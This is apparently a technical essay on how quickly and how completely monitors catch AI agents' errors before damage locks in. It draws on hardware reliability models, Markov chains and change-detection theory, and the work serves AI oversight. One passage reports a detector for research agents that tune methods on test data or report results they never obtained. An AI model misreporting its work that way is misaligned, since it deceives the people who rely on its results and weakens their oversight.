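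Self-recovery has a precedent in hardware, where some faults are brief disturbances that pass. Geist describes recovery models with three exits: the machine switches to working parts, the disturbance passes and the machine carries on, or the fault alone brings down the system. The probability of each exit is the probability that it would occur without interference, multiplied by the chance that the interfering event does not occur before that exit is complete. In the example with both self-recovery and damage, the detector would reach half of the errors if there were no damage. Detection and self-recovery have a combined rate of 0.4, so 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1), or 80%, of those detections would come before damage, which gives the same 40 out of 100.

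Data from Rahman and colleagues suggest that an agent's remarks about its own mistakes should not be treated as detections and credited with the recoveries that follow. In software tasks, agents recovered from 76% of their first mistakes both when they noticed them and when they did not. In computer use, the figures were 18% and 16%. Pooling the two kinds of task would make noticing look harmful, because agents noticed their mistakes mostly in computer use, where recovery was rare whether or not they noticed.

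A language model judged whether the agent had noticed its mistake, and agents may notice their worst mistakes more often, which could hide a benefit of noticing. Still, the comparison gives no reason to credit those recoveries to detection. It seems safer to count them all under σ and reserve μ for detections that change what happens next.

### Coverage as an average over detection times

With a constant damage rate, effective coverage doesn't require any assumption about the shape of the detection times. An error detected at time D is still reversible with probability e^(−βD). For an instant response, effective coverage is the average of this quantity:

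effective coverage = E[e^(−βD)]

An immediate detection counts fully, and later detections count for progressively less. Errors that nobody ever detects contribute zero. The calculation resembles discounting a future payment, with β as the interest rate.

This function of β is the Laplace transform of D. In *Laplace Transforms of Improper Random Variables*, Prabhu and Hlynka (2021) credit van Dantzig with interpreting the transform as the probability that an event happens before a randomly timed "catastrophe", and they extend this interpretation to events that may never happen. In their example, customers join a queue at a rate of 4 but can be served at a rate of only 3, so the queue may never empty. As the catastrophe rate goes to zero, the transform approaches 0.75, the probability that the queue ever empties. For a detector, the same limit is c, the probability of eventual detection, and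 the transform's value at the actual damage rate is the effective coverage.

Suppose a test plants five errors, and a monitor detects four of them after 1, 2, 4 and 10 minutes but never finds the fifth. Then c is 0.8. With β = 0.1, effective coverage is

(0.905 + 0.819 + 0.670 + 0.368 + 0) / 5 = 0.55

The planted errors must be harmless during the test, because damage would remove some later detections from the record. As Nantais and colleagues note, a response delay multiplies the result by the same factor as before, because the transform of a sum of independent times is the product of their transforms.

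When damage is slow compared with detection, there is a simpler version. For small values of βD, e^(−βD) is close to 1 − βD, and the average becomes

effective coverage ≈ c − β × (mean detection time)

Arlat and colleagues use this form for hardware. Their *equivalent coverage* is the share of faults eventually handled, minus the rate of the interfering event times the mean coverage time. They keep only the first correction from a series that continues with higher powers of the handling time.

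The mean in this formula is the sum of the finite detection times divided by the total number of errors, including undetected ones. In the test above, it is 17/5, or 3.4 minutes. Using the ordinary average over the four detected errors, 4.25 minutes, would subtract too much.

| Damage rate per minute | Exact effective coverage | First-order approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.767 | 0.766 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
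| 0.3 | 0.33 | −0.22 |

The approximation is never too high, but at the fastest damage rate it gives a negative probability. Hardware engineers don't have this problem because their systems recover much faster than new faults arrive. In one of Geist's examples, the correction is about two in a hundred million. An agent's damage rate multiplied by its mean detection time can easily be near 1, so calculations for agents should use the exact average.

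*Estimation of time-dependent coverage* (Arlat and Crouzet, 1996) found that detection delays in hardware can have an extremely important effect on dependability, but that the shape of their distribution matters little in systems that eventually handle nearly all faults. The approximation also explains this finding, because its first correction contains only the mean delay and the shape enters through the later terms. Those terms are large for agents, so the shape can matter a good deal.

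### From one error to a whole run

A run can contain many errors, each with its own race. Wang and colleagues model this with a chain of three states. A run is *clean* if it contains no open error, *contaminated* if it does, and *failed* once the damage is irreversible. At each step:

- a clean run becomes contaminated with probability q;
- a contaminated run becomes clean again with probability r, fails with probability b, or stays contaminated;
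- a failed run stays failed.

The values q = 0.03 and b = 0.05, with r varying from 0 to 0.25, are illustrative, not measured. Recovery and failure cannot both happen in the same step, so effective coverage per error is r/(r + b), with no correction for ties. At r = 0.25, effective coverage is 0.25/0.30, or 83%.

New errors arrive in 3% of the clean steps, and one in six of them ends in failure. The effective failure rate is therefore

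q × b / (r + b) = 0.03 × 0.05 / 0.30 = 0.005 per step

At this rate, a run survives 100 steps with probability 0.995^100, or about 61%. If every error were immediately fatal, the probability would be 0.97^100, or about 5%.

Arlat and colleagues' general method for calculating such rates is to multiply the transition rates along the path to failure and divide by the total exit rate of each state in between. The method requires that the system can get from any working state to any other, and that it handles faults much faster than they occur. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), which fits chains to recorded agent runs and adds an end state for completed tasks, likewise obtains a classical failure-rate model only in the limit of rare failures.

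The three-state chain is small enough to calculate exactly, so we can see what the shortcut costs.

| Recovery chance r | Effective coverage | Failure rate per step | Survival to step 100, shortcut | Survival to step 100, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.030 | 5% | 11% |
| 0.05 | 50% | 0.015 | 22% | 31% |
| 0.10 | 67% | 0.010 | 37% | 44% |
| 0.25 | 83% | 0.005 | 61% | 64% |

The shortcut is too pessimistic in every row. It counts a failure at the moment of the error, but in the full chain the damage takes time, and no new error starts while another is open. McGough, Smotherman and Trivedi (1985) proved in *Conservativeness of Reliability Estimates Based on Instantaneous Coverage* that replacing the error-handling process with a single coverage number gives a lower bound on reliability. Geist adds that the bound holds for any distribution of recovery times, although its accuracy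 depends on how far apart the fault and recovery rates are. At r = 0.25, a contaminated run settles in about 3 steps and errors start about 33 clean steps apart, so the bound is close. At r = 0, settling takes 20 steps and the bound is less than half the true value.

The guarantee covers only "survival", which in the chain means that the run has not failed yet. At r = 0.25 and step 100, 58% of runs are clean and another 6% are contaminated. If an agent's run ends there and somebody uses its output, the contaminated 6% may well be failures too. The shortcut's 61% is higher than the 58% probability of a clean finish, so it is no longer a safe estimate. A final check that catches open errors would bring the two figures closer together.

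A task can still be completed after a failure if somebody notices and restarts it. Wang and Lu derive the expected number of steps, including restarts. With a failure rate of 0.005 per step, a 100-step task takes 130 steps on average. With a rate of 0.03, it takes about 670. Effective coverage therefore affects how many steps a task takes even when every failure is visible and harmless.

The restarts in that calculation begin from a clean state. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) models the case in which the failed attempt stays in the agent's working text and raises the error rate of the next one. If the failure rate per step doubles to 0.01 after a failed attempt, the chance that a retry succeeds drops from 61% to 37%, and the average number of attempts the task needs rises from 1.7 to 2.1.

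### When one coverage number is not enough

Averages can hide differences between kinds of error. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (2026) separates syntactic errors, such as a malformed command that the software rejects, from semantic errors, where the command is wrong but runs without an error message. The model uses a separate recovery rate for each kind.

Suppose half of the errors in the three-state chain are syntactic, with r = 0.45, and half are semantic, with r = 0.05. Effective coverage is then 90% for the syntactic errors and 50% for the semantic ones, or 70% overall. Calculating it from the average r, which is still 0.25, gives 83%. The true failure rate is 0.009 per step instead of 0.005, and by the shortcut, survival over 100 steps is 40% instead of 61%. The lower bound doesn't protect against this mistake, which comes from averaging the recovery chances before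 calculating coverage.

If a new model then stopped making syntactic errors, effective coverage would fall from 70% to 50%. The agent would still fail less often, at a rate of 0.0075 per step, because it would make half as many errors. Two agents' coverage numbers are comparable only if the agents make similar kinds of errors.

The chain also assumes that a repaired run is as good as one that never went wrong. Wang and colleagues collect several results that suggest otherwise. In one experiment, putting wrong outputs into a model's history lowered its later accuracy. In SWE-agent, an early coding agent that ran on GPT-4, 90.5% of edits eventually succeeded, but only 57.2% did so after a failed edit. The SWE-agent gap partly reflects harder tasks, so the experiment is better evidence that earlier errors cause later ones. If the first repaired error doubled q from 0.03 to 0.06, the failure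 rate would double from then on, even if effective coverage per error stayed the same. A model of such a run needs a fourth state for "repaired but more error-prone".

Finally, the discounting formula depends on a constant damage rate. Wang and Lu prove that, among damage hazards that depend only on how long the process has been running, this is nearly the only case in which the formula works. In discrete time, a single value of the transform is enough for every distribution of detection times only if the hazard is constant from the second step on. The first step may differ, which is also how the formula accounts for whether checking or damage comes first. In continuous time, the hazard has to be constant throughout. When an error becomes more or less dangerous with age, the calculation has to use the integral with the whole damage curve.

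## How the shapes of the two hazards matter

If detection and damage both have a constant rate of 0.1 per step, each takes ten steps on average, and the formula μ/(μ + β) gives an effective coverage of 50%. But coverage also depends on how the times are distributed around that average. In the table below, one event has a constant hazard of 0.1 per step. The other also takes ten steps on average, but the distribution of its times differs from row to row. In every row, the response is instant, every error is detectable, and time is continuous.

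| Timing of the other event | Coverage if it is the damage | Coverage if it is the detection |
|---|---|---|
| Always at step 10 | 63% | 37% |
| Constant hazard of 0.1 | 50% | 50% |
| Half at once, half at step 20 | 43% | 57% |

Both averages are ten steps in every cell, yet coverage ranges from 37% to 63%. Irregular damage lowers it, and irregular detection raises it.

### Why irregular timing has opposite effects

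If the detection rate μ is constant, an error with a fix window of B steps has a 1 − e^(−μB) chance of being repaired in time. At μ = 0.1 per step, the first ten steps of a window raise this chance from zero to 63%. The next ten add only 23 points, because the detector has already found most of the errors. So if two errors have windows of ten steps each, moving all ten steps from one to the other lowers the first error's chance by 63 points and raises the second's by 23. The average chance falls from 63% to 43%.

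With a constant damage hazard β, an error detected after D steps is still reversible with probability e^(−βD). At β = 0.1, waiting ten steps lowers this probability by 63 percentage points, and waiting another ten lowers it by 23. Suppose two errors are each detected after ten steps. If one were detected immediately and the other after twenty steps, the average probability would rise from 37% to 57%, because the gain from the earlier detection is larger than the loss from the later one.

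By Jensen's inequality, spreading out the inputs without changing their mean lowers the average of a concave function, such as 1 − e^(−μB), and raises the average of a convex one, such as e^(−βD). When detection and damage each take ten steps on average, the highest possible coverage is therefore 63% for any damage distribution if the detection hazard is constant, and the lowest possible is 37% for any detection distribution if the damage hazard is constant.

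When times are widely spread, coverage can take almost any value for a given mean. Suppose 99% of errors lock in at once and 1% lock in after 1,000 steps. The mean window is ten steps, but coverage is about 1%. If instead the detector caught 99% of errors at once and the rest after 1,000 steps, coverage would be about 99%. A mean detection time is therefore weak evidence about coverage unless we know something about the spread.

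### Fixed deadlines reward punctual detection

A fixed deadline produces a curve that is neither concave nor convex, because detection saves a task only if it comes before the deadline. If damage always comes at step 10, a detector that always finds the error at step 9 saves every task, and one that always finds it at step 11 saves none.

Detectors with constant hazards and the same two means would save 67% and 60% of the tasks. Irregular timing loses a third of the tasks when the average detection is slightly early, but saves most of them when it is slightly late. Making a punctual detector two steps faster can therefore raise the share of tasks saved by 100 percentage points, while the same improvement in an irregular detector's mean raises it by seven.

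Detecting errors at a predictable time helps this much only if the time of damage is equally predictable. If damage comes at step 8 or step 12 with equal probability, detection at step 9 and detection at step 11 both save half of the tasks. The scheduled email that goes out at nine o'clock sets a fixed deadline, but most fix windows vary too much for anyone to time detection just before they close. Both cases also arise in hardware, and Dugan and Trivedi give methods for interfering events at fixed times and at random ones.

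### What determines the shape of the damage

Damage from single irreversible actions is front-loaded. A deletion or a payment does its harm at once, while an error that has not led to such an action may stay harmless for a long time. The last row of the table is a crude version of this pattern. The failed runs that Zhao and colleagues annotated look similar, since 39% of the decisive errors left no steps for recovery and 20% left more than ten steps.

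The damage hazard can fall in pooled data even if no individual error becomes safer with age, because the more dangerous errors cause damage early, leaving those that act more slowly. The same effect occurs when tasks of unequal difficulty are pooled.

The hazard rises over time when damage has to accumulate before it becomes irreversible. Suppose lock-in requires four stages, such as four pieces of work that each build on the one before. If each stage has a constant completion rate of 0.4 per step, all four still take ten steps on average. If the error is undetected when a stage begins, the chance that the stage finishes before a detector with μ = 0.1 finds the error is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1), or 80%. The chance that all four finish before detection is 0.8⁴, or 41%, so coverage is 59%, close to the 63% for a fixed deadline.

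A limit on the number of steps can have a similar effect. Suppose 40 steps remain when the error occurs, and each step of work built on it adds half a step to the eventual repair. The task is recoverable for about 27 steps, after which the repair would take more steps than the run has left, so this kind of damage has something very close to a deadline.

In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured whether failures happen suddenly or gradually. They took failed runs of a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs with automatic tests. For selected steps of each run, they rebuilt the state of the machine, restarted the agent from there at least eight times, and counted how often it succeeded. These success rates form a curve that starts at the agent's normal rate for the task and ends at zero. They call a failure a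 *cliff* if a single drop accounts for at least half of the loss, and *erosion* otherwise.

Of 47 failures by an agent running on the model Qwen3.6-27B, 17 were cliffs and 30 were erosions. A weaker agent had 20 cliffs and 40 erosions. About two thirds of the failures were therefore erosions, in which no single step accounted for most of the loss.

A cliff can occur without an irreversible action. In a run on the plotting library Matplotlib, the success rate fell from 9 in 32 to 0 in 32 at step 6, when the agent ran a search and turned to the wrong part of the code. The search changed nothing on the machine, and restarting from step 5 would have restored the earlier success rate, so the task was lost only if the agent kept its new diagnosis. In 35 of the 47 failures, the largest drop came at or before the agent's first edit.

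The counts have several limitations. The threshold of one half is a convention, and the counts cover only tasks that the agent solved in two to six of eight attempts. Some erosion occurs because the agent runs out of steps, since each restart had only what remained of the original 100. In the main experiment, 31% of the restarted runs used up their steps, and for the weaker agent 58% did. When Shen and colleagues repeated ten of the curves with the full 100 steps, eight kept their classification.

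The counts also don't give a damage hazard directly. In a cliff, the agent loses the task at a particular moment, which can come immediately after the error or much later. Erosion is a bigger problem for the model because it makes any single value of B somewhat arbitrary.

### What determines the shape of the detection

With periodic review, the detection hazard spikes at each review. Maintenance engineers have studied this case with *delay-time models*, in which a component becomes defective some time before it fails. *Optimal test interval for a monotone safety system* describes the basic model, in which inspections take place at regular intervals and an inspection identifies the defect if it falls between the defect's onset and the failure.

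Suppose a reviewer looks at an agent's work every 20 steps and always recognizes an open error. If errors start at random points between reviews, the wait is anywhere from 0 to 20 steps, with a mean of ten. Against constant damage, coverage is

(1 − e^(−βT)) / (βT)

where T is the interval between reviews. For β = 0.1 and T = 20, this is 43%.

For a fixed number of reviews, regular timing gives higher coverage than random timing. If reviews come completely at random but still average 20 steps apart, the detection rate is 0.05 and coverage falls to 33%. The mean wait is 20 steps, twice as long as with regular reviews, because more errors start in the long gaps than in the short ones. Irregular detection did better in the table, but that comparison held the average wait fixed, not the number of reviews.

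Random reviews are better than regular ones if errors tend to occur soon after a review. If the reviewer approves a plan every 20 steps and the agent always makes its mistake in the first action afterwards, every error goes unreviewed for the full 20 steps. Coverage is then only 14% with regular reviews, but still 33% with random ones.

A reviewer who recognizes only half of the open errors gets more chances to catch the ones they missed, but these chances help little. With regular reviews, the first look after an error catches about 22 errors in 100 in time to reverse them, and all later looks together catch fewer than two more, because few errors are still reversible 20 steps later.

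Detection starts late when an error is visible only in its effects. If the damage hazard is constant, a late start lowers coverage by the same factor as a response delay of the same length. The earlier example of a five-step delay, with μ = 0.2 and β = 0.1, therefore also describes an error that shows no sign for its first five steps. The mean detection time is then ten steps, and coverage is 40%, compared with 50% for a constant detection hazard with the same mean. In the wrong-directory run, the first sign came 21 steps after the error. At the same damage rate, even a detector that responded instantly to that sign would reach only 12% coverage. Coverage could improve further only if the error became visible sooner or the damage happened more slowly.

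A mixture of obvious and obscure errors gives a detection hazard that starts high and falls. Zhao and colleagues tested a monitor that judged from the beginning of a run whether the run had already locked in. When the monitor was given only the name of the task, it detected 38% of the locked-in cases caused by problems in the environment, which tend to show in the agent's behavior. It detected only 3% of those caused by ignored requirements, but 22% when it was also given the task's core requirements.

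These are shares of cases, not rates per step, but they suggest that one detector can have very different hazards for different kinds of error. If half the errors take two steps to find on average and half take 18, the overall mean is ten steps and coverage against constant damage is 60%. This is better than the 50% for a uniform detector, but coverage is 83% for the easy errors and 36% for the hard ones.

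### Damage that grows instead of striking once

Many errors cause harm gradually rather than at a single moment. An agent that works from a wrong assumption may waste a little more effort at every step, or give a false figure to more and more people. For these errors, the expected loss is more useful than the probability of detection before a deadline.

Let ℓ(t) be the loss per step at time t after the error, if the error is still undetected. The loss at that moment counts only if detection has not yet happened, so

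expected loss = ∫ ℓ(t) P(D > t) dt, from 0 to infinity

If the loss rate is constant, this is the loss per step multiplied by the mean detection time, so for a given mean, the shape of the detection hazard makes no difference. The wasted pages in the wrong-directory run roughly fit this case, since each step added about as much useless work as the last.

Now suppose the loss rate grows exponentially, starting at ℓ₀ and increasing at rate g per step. With constant detection at rate μ, the integral becomes

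ℓ₀ ∫ e^(gt) e^(−μt) dt = ℓ₀ / (μ − g)

This holds only if g is less than μ. Otherwise the integral is infinite. For example, at μ = 0.1, the share of errors still undetected halves about every seven steps. If the loss rate doubles in that time or less, each period of that length adds at least as much to the expected loss as the one before.

A run that ends after T steps has a finite expected loss:

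ℓ₀ × (e^((g−μ)T) − 1) / (g − μ)

or ℓ₀T when g equals μ. This assumes that the loss stops when the run does. The table gives the expected loss for μ = 0.1, in multiples of the loss in the first step.

| Growth rate g | Run ends after 50 steps | Run ends after 100 steps | No end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 18 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.09 | 39 | 63 | 100 |
| 0.10 | 50 | 100 | no finite value |
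| 0.15 | 224 | 2,948 | no finite value |

Below the threshold, making a run longer eventually stops adding to the expected loss, but above it the expected loss depends almost entirely on the run's length. At g = 0.15, doubling the run from 50 to 100 steps makes the expected loss 13 times as large, even though the detector finds more than 99% of the errors in the first 50 steps.

Almost all of that loss comes from very few errors. In the 100-step run, fewer than 2 in 10,000 errors are still undetected at step 86, but they account for more than half of the loss. A test with 1,000 planted errors would probably include no errors that last this long, so it would make the system look much safer than it is.

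The growth also reverses the earlier ranking of detectors. The loss from an error detected at time D is ℓ₀(e^(gD) − 1)/g, which rises more steeply as D increases, so by Jensen's inequality, variation in detection time now raises the average loss for a given mean. For g = 0.05 and a mean detection time of ten steps, the expected loss is 13ℓ₀ if detection always comes at step 10, 17ℓ₀ if half of errors are detected immediately and half at step 20, and 20ℓ₀ if the detection hazard is constant. The detector that always takes ten steps is now the best of the three, though it was the worst against a constant damage hazard.

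Undetected errors do even more damage. If 5% of errors stay undetected until the end of a 100-step run with g = 0.05, the expected loss rises from 20 to about 166.

Exponential growth is most plausible when an error can copy itself. For example, one agent may put a false statement into shared notes, and other agents may repeat it in documents that still more agents read. Growth has to slow once most of the readers have seen the statement, so the real expected loss is never infinite. When the model gives an infinite expected loss, something other than the detector, such as the length of the run or the number of readers, is limiting the damage. Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Shen and colleagues measured g, and a fall in an agent's chance of success is not evidence of exponential growth, since that chance can't fall below zero.

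### Why the shape matters little in hardware

Research on hardware seems to contradict this. Arlat and Crouzet found that the shape of the delays matters little when eventual coverage is high, so they proposed a simple model with a constant hazard. If that conclusion applied to agents, most of the distinctions above would be unnecessary.

High eventual coverage isn't enough, since the detectors in the opening table all find every error eventually but still differ in effective coverage. The delay also has to be short compared with the time until damage, as with the first-order approximation. The table below shows effective coverage for three shapes as the product of the damage rate and the mean delay increases, assuming that damage has a constant hazard and eventual detection is certain.

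| Damage rate × mean delay | Always after the mean delay | Constant hazard | Half at once, half after twice the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| 0.1 | 90.5% | 90.9% | 90.9% |
| 1 | 37% | 50% | 57% |
| 3 | 5% | 25% | 50% |

For these shapes, the differences are negligible until the product gets well above 0.1.

The delay can still matter when its shape does not. If a computer never handles 1 in 10,000 faults and the product is 0.001, the delay causes losses in about 10 more cases per 10,000, which makes the total 11 times as large. Switching from a constant hazard to a fixed delay changes that total by less than 0.1%. Whether the delay matters depends on how the product compares with the share of faults never handled. Arlat and colleagues made essentially this comparison in a model of a duplicated computer. Their model was based on one used to evaluate signalling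 systems for the French railways.

A short average delay isn't quite enough either, because rare long delays can account for most of it. If the product is again 0.001, but 9,999 errors in 10,000 have no delay and the last has a delay ten times the mean time to damage, the delay causes about 1 loss per 10,000 errors. The unusual shape reduces losses in this example, but a calculation that used only the mean would overestimate them by a factor of ten.

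NASA's work on reliability software in the 1980s reflects these conditions. White (1984) derived easily computed bounds for well-designed systems whose recovery times have small means and variances. The SURE program, which calculates bounds of this type, needs the mean and standard deviation of a recovery time but not its full distribution. Dotson (1987), in *Validation of the SURE Program, phase 1*, compared the program's bounds with exact solutions for fifteen models. The exact answer was always between the bounds, but the bounds tended to move apart when recovery was slow or faults arrived quickly, which is where one would expect the missing details of the distribution to matter.

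The damage hazard also has to be roughly constant over the length of the delay. If 1% of errors do their damage at once, a detector with a fixed delay loses all of that 1%. A detector with the same mean delay that acts before the damage in half of these cases loses only 0.5% of errors. The shape of the delay distribution therefore changes the losses by a factor of two, however short the mean delay is.

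Agents do not seem to meet these conditions. In the failed runs of Zhao and colleagues, the median fix window was one step, while visible signs typically came about ten steps after the error. The product is therefore probably above 1 for many errors, although a sample of failures overstates it by omitting errors that agents repaired in time. The damage hazard also cannot be constant, because a large share of errors lock in at once. High eventual coverage is doubtful too, since the monitor in that study recognized at most 29% of the locked-in cases.

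A constant hazard only approximated how hardware behaves. Finelli (1987) found that no single distribution fitted all the measured sets of fault-detection times, and that none of the factors controlled in the experiment explained the differences between them. Engineers could still use a constant hazard because the choice hardly affected their results. Anyone modelling an agent has to check the hazard's shape before relying on the simple formula.

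Some agent systems are closer to the hardware case. If a monitor must approve every command before it runs, and the error is visible in the command, the detection delay is zero for the errors the monitor recognizes. The shape of the delay distribution then has no effect, and coverage depends on the share of errors the monitor recognizes.

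## When faster detection beats higher eventual detection

Suppose a team is choosing between two detectors for its agent. The fast detector can find 80% of errors and takes one step on average to find them, a detection rate of 1 per step. The slow detector can find 99% but takes ten steps on average, a rate of 0.1 per step. The slow detector would score better on a test using finished transcripts, since it misses 1 error in 100 and the fast one misses 20 in 100.

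In a live run, the answer depends on the damage rate. With instant responses, effective coverage is cμ/(μ + β), so at a damage rate of 0.2 per step the detectors save

fast: 0.80 × 1 / (1 + 0.2) = 67%

slow: 0.99 × 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.2) = 33%

| Damage rate per step | Mean time to damage | Fast detector saves | Slow detector saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,000 steps | 80% | 98% |
| 0.01 | 100 steps | 79% | 90% |
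| 0.027 | 37 steps | 78% | 78% |
| 0.1 | 10 steps | 73% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 5 steps | 67% | 33% |
| 1 | 1 step | 40% | 9% |

### Where the two detectors tie

Setting the two coverages equal and solving for β gives the damage rate at which the choice makes no difference:

β = μ_F μ_S (c_S − c_F) / (c_F μ_F − c_S μ_S)

The fast detector (F) and the slow one (S) are equally likely to catch an error before it does damage when the damage rate is 0.1 × 0.19 / (0.8 − 0.099), or 0.027 per step. At that rate, damage takes about 37 steps on average. The slow detector is more likely to catch the error in time at lower damage rates, and the fast one at higher rates.

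The denominator compares the detectors' values of c × μ, the share of all errors that each finds per step at the start. If the fast detector's value is not higher, the two never tie, and the detector with the higher eventual detection is better at every damage rate.

The tie depends mostly on the slow detector. Making the fast detector instantaneous would move the tie from 37 steps to only 42, but doubling the slow detector's speed would move it to 16.

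A response delay that is the same for both detectors lowers their coverage by the same factor, so it doesn't change the damage rate at which they tie. But a thorough detector may also explain the error better, which speeds up the repair. At a damage rate of 0.2, the slow detector would match the fast one's coverage if the response to its alarms were 3.5 steps shorter than the response to the fast detector's alarms. That is possible only if the response to a fast alarm takes at least 3.5 steps.

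The fast detector is also the better choice at any damage rate if an error occurs fewer than about 17 steps before the end of the run and nobody checks the work afterwards. Even without any damage, the slow detector takes that long to find as many errors as the fast one.

*RIDAR* (Siow, Xin and colleagues, 2026) describes a thorough detector and a fast one that look for violations of research integrity by AI agents doing scientific research, such as tuning a method on the test data or reporting results the agent never obtained. In the thorough version, one model reads the finished record segment by segment and proposes violations, and another checks the proposals and searches for omissions. This version found 83% of the violations human experts had marked in 60 runs, but only after the runs were over. The fast version drops the second model and reads the record as it grows, so it can warn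 the agent before the run ends. With it, the average number of violations left at the end of a run fell from 14.9 to 9.4.

The faster detection came with missed violations. In 8 of the 60 matched pairs, the monitored run ended with more violations than the unmonitored one. Of the 67 violations left in those eight monitored runs, the fast detector had missed 57 and found another 7 too late for its feedback to reach the agent. These are the worst pairs, so these proportions don't describe the other runs. The thorough version of the detector counted the violations, and its first reading used the same model as the fast version. Violations that this model tends to miss may therefore be missing from both averages, and the true reduction could be smaller.

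The system that Siow and colleagues built keeps the session open when the agent tries to finish, while the detector reads the remaining steps. This delay matters little for a false statement in a report, because the harm begins when somebody receives the report. Misreported results and inflated contributions made up 58% of the violations found in 300 unmonitored runs. The slow detector is therefore better for many of these violations, while the fast detector is better for a file deletion in the same run.

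### Why speed can add more

The case for speed is narrower than the opening example suggests. Economists measure this kind of sensitivity with an *elasticity*, the percentage change in a result for a 1% change in one of its inputs. For effective coverage, the elasticities are

eventual detection probability c: 1

detection rate μ: β / (μ + β)

The elasticity of effective coverage with respect to detection speed, μ, is always below 1. Raising eventual detection, c, by 1% raises effective coverage by 1%, but raising μ by 1% raises it by only half a percent when μ = β, and by less when detection is faster than damage. A large increase in c also raises effective coverage more than the same proportional increase in μ.

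Speed can still add more in practice because c can't exceed 100%, while the formula sets no upper limit on speed. A detector with c = 0.95 and μ = β saves 47.5% of errors. Perfect eventual detection would raise this to 50%, but doubling the speed would raise it to 63%.

This argument holds only if the detector already finds most errors. With c = 0.3 and μ = β, effective coverage is 15%. Doubling c raises it to 30%, while doubling the speed raises it to only 20%. When μ = β, doubling the speed helps more than raising c to 100% only if c is already above 75%. The monitor in the coding-agent study by Zhao and colleagues recognized at most 29% of the locked-in cases, so a team with a similar monitor should probably improve its ability to recognize errors before making it faster.

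A team can't choose between the two improvements from the elasticities alone, because one may cost more than the other. For example, doubling a detector's speed might require running it twice as often, while halving its misses might require a much stronger model.

In disease screening, too, testing more often can prevent more infections than using a more sensitive test. *Assessment of SARS-CoV-2 Screening Strategies to Permit the Safe Reopening* models 5,000 students over an 80-day semester. Weekly testing with a test that detects 70% of infections led to 1,840 infections. Switching to a test that detects 90% reduced the number to 1,118, while using the original test every day reduced it to 162. Using the more sensitive test every day reduced it to 149. A review, *Optimization of Screening Strategies for COVID-19*, reports that Larremore and colleagues similarly concluded that the frequency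 of testing and the speed of the results matter more than the test's sensitivity.

Faster detection may be less valuable for an agent than in screening for infections, for two reasons. Infections multiply, so detecting them late is especially harmful. Daily testing also gives an imperfect test many more chances to find the same infection, which raises eventual detection as well as speed. But a monitor that rereads the same false belief at every step may misjudge it every time.

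### When eventual detection matters more

An error that ends in damage was either one the detector could never find or one it would have found too late. With instant responses, the two shares are

never detectable: 1 − c

detectable, but too late: c × β / (μ + β)

For c = 0.95 and μ = β, 5% of errors are undetectable, and another 47.5% are detectable but do their damage before they are found. Perfect eventual detection would add only 2.5 points to the share of errors caught in time, because half of the errors that are now undetectable would still do their damage before a detector of that speed found them.

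To see which side has more room for improvement, we can compare the gain from perfect eventual detection, (1 − c)μ/(μ + β), with the gain from instant detection, cβ/(μ + β). Speed has more to offer when

β / μ > (1 − c) / c

The left side is the damage rate divided by the detection rate. The right side is the ratio of undetectable errors to detectable ones, which is close to 1 − c for a good detector. At c = 0.95, faster detection can help more than higher eventual detection once the damage rate exceeds about 5% of the detection rate. At c = 0.29, the damage rate must exceed about 2.4 times the detection rate.

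Essentially the same threshold determines whether faster detection or higher eventual detection matters more in the duplicated computer that Arlat and colleagues modelled. Each of its two units checks itself, and whenever the system is active, a further procedure compares the units, which the model assumes it does perfectly. The computer fails catastrophically if a unit's own checks never catch a fault or if both units are in error at once. Arlat and colleagues divided a unit's fault rate by the speed at which its checks reach a decision, and compared the result with the share of faults that the checks never handle. For ordinary hardware the first quantity is far smaller than the second, which is why eventual coverage mattered most.

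If an agent works on a copy of the data and a person reviews the result before anything leaves the copy, most errors stay reversible until the review. The damage rate is then close to zero, and the more thorough detector is the better choice. If the same agent gets access to the live database, the faster detector can become the better choice, even though neither detector has changed.

### The price of speed

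Any detector can raise the alarm sooner by acting on weaker evidence, but it will then raise more false alarms. The theory of *quickest change detection* describes this trade-off. It assumes that observations follow one probability distribution until some unknown moment and a different one afterwards. For an agent, that moment would be the error, and the observations could be its commands and their results.

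Albert Shiryaev's version of the problem treats the time of the change as random. It minimizes the average delay while limiting the probability of an alarm before the change. Gary Lorden's 1971 version makes no assumption about when the change comes. It minimizes the worst-case delay while requiring the average time between false alarms to be at least γ, according to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work.

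For large γ, the shortest possible delay is approximately

delay ≈ ln γ / I

according to the survey by Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*. I is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, which measures how much evidence of the change an average observation provides. A method called CUSUM comes close to this limit. It adds up the evidence for a change, resets the total to zero whenever it becomes negative, and raises the alarm when it reaches a threshold.

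Because of the logarithm, false alarms can become much rarer at a moderate cost in delay. If I is 0.5 per step, one false alarm per 100 steps requires a delay of about 9 steps, and one per 10,000 steps requires about 18. If the delay is nearly fixed, effective coverage against a constant damage rate becomes

effective coverage ≈ e^(−β ln γ / I) = γ^(−β/I)

With β = 0.05, coverage falls from 63% to 40% as γ rises from 100 to 10,000. Each tenfold decrease in false alarms reduces the remaining coverage by about a fifth. The reduction would be smaller if each step provided more evidence or if damage came more slowly.

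The formula gives a minimum delay, and real detectors can be much slower. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies the theory to the moment when a language model starts to hallucinate. The theoretical minimum is about 1.3 tokens at a 1% false-alarm rate. A trained detector took 11 to 13 tokens, and a simpler one that scored each token individually took 31. The trained detector's figure is an average over only the cases it caught, so it measures speed but not eventual detection. A detector that misses difficult cases can look faster on such an average.

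*False alarms over a whole run.* A false-alarm rate of 2 or 3% per check sounds low, but an agent's run contains many checks. If they are independent, the share of good runs that the detector stops at least once in 50 checks is

1 − 0.98^50 = 64%

1 − 0.97^50 = 78%

To stop only 5% of good runs, the false-alarm rate per check has to be about 0.1%. In the example with I = 0.5 and β = 0.05, cutting this rate from 2% to 0.1% raises the delay from about 8 steps to 14 and lowers effective coverage from 68% to 50%.

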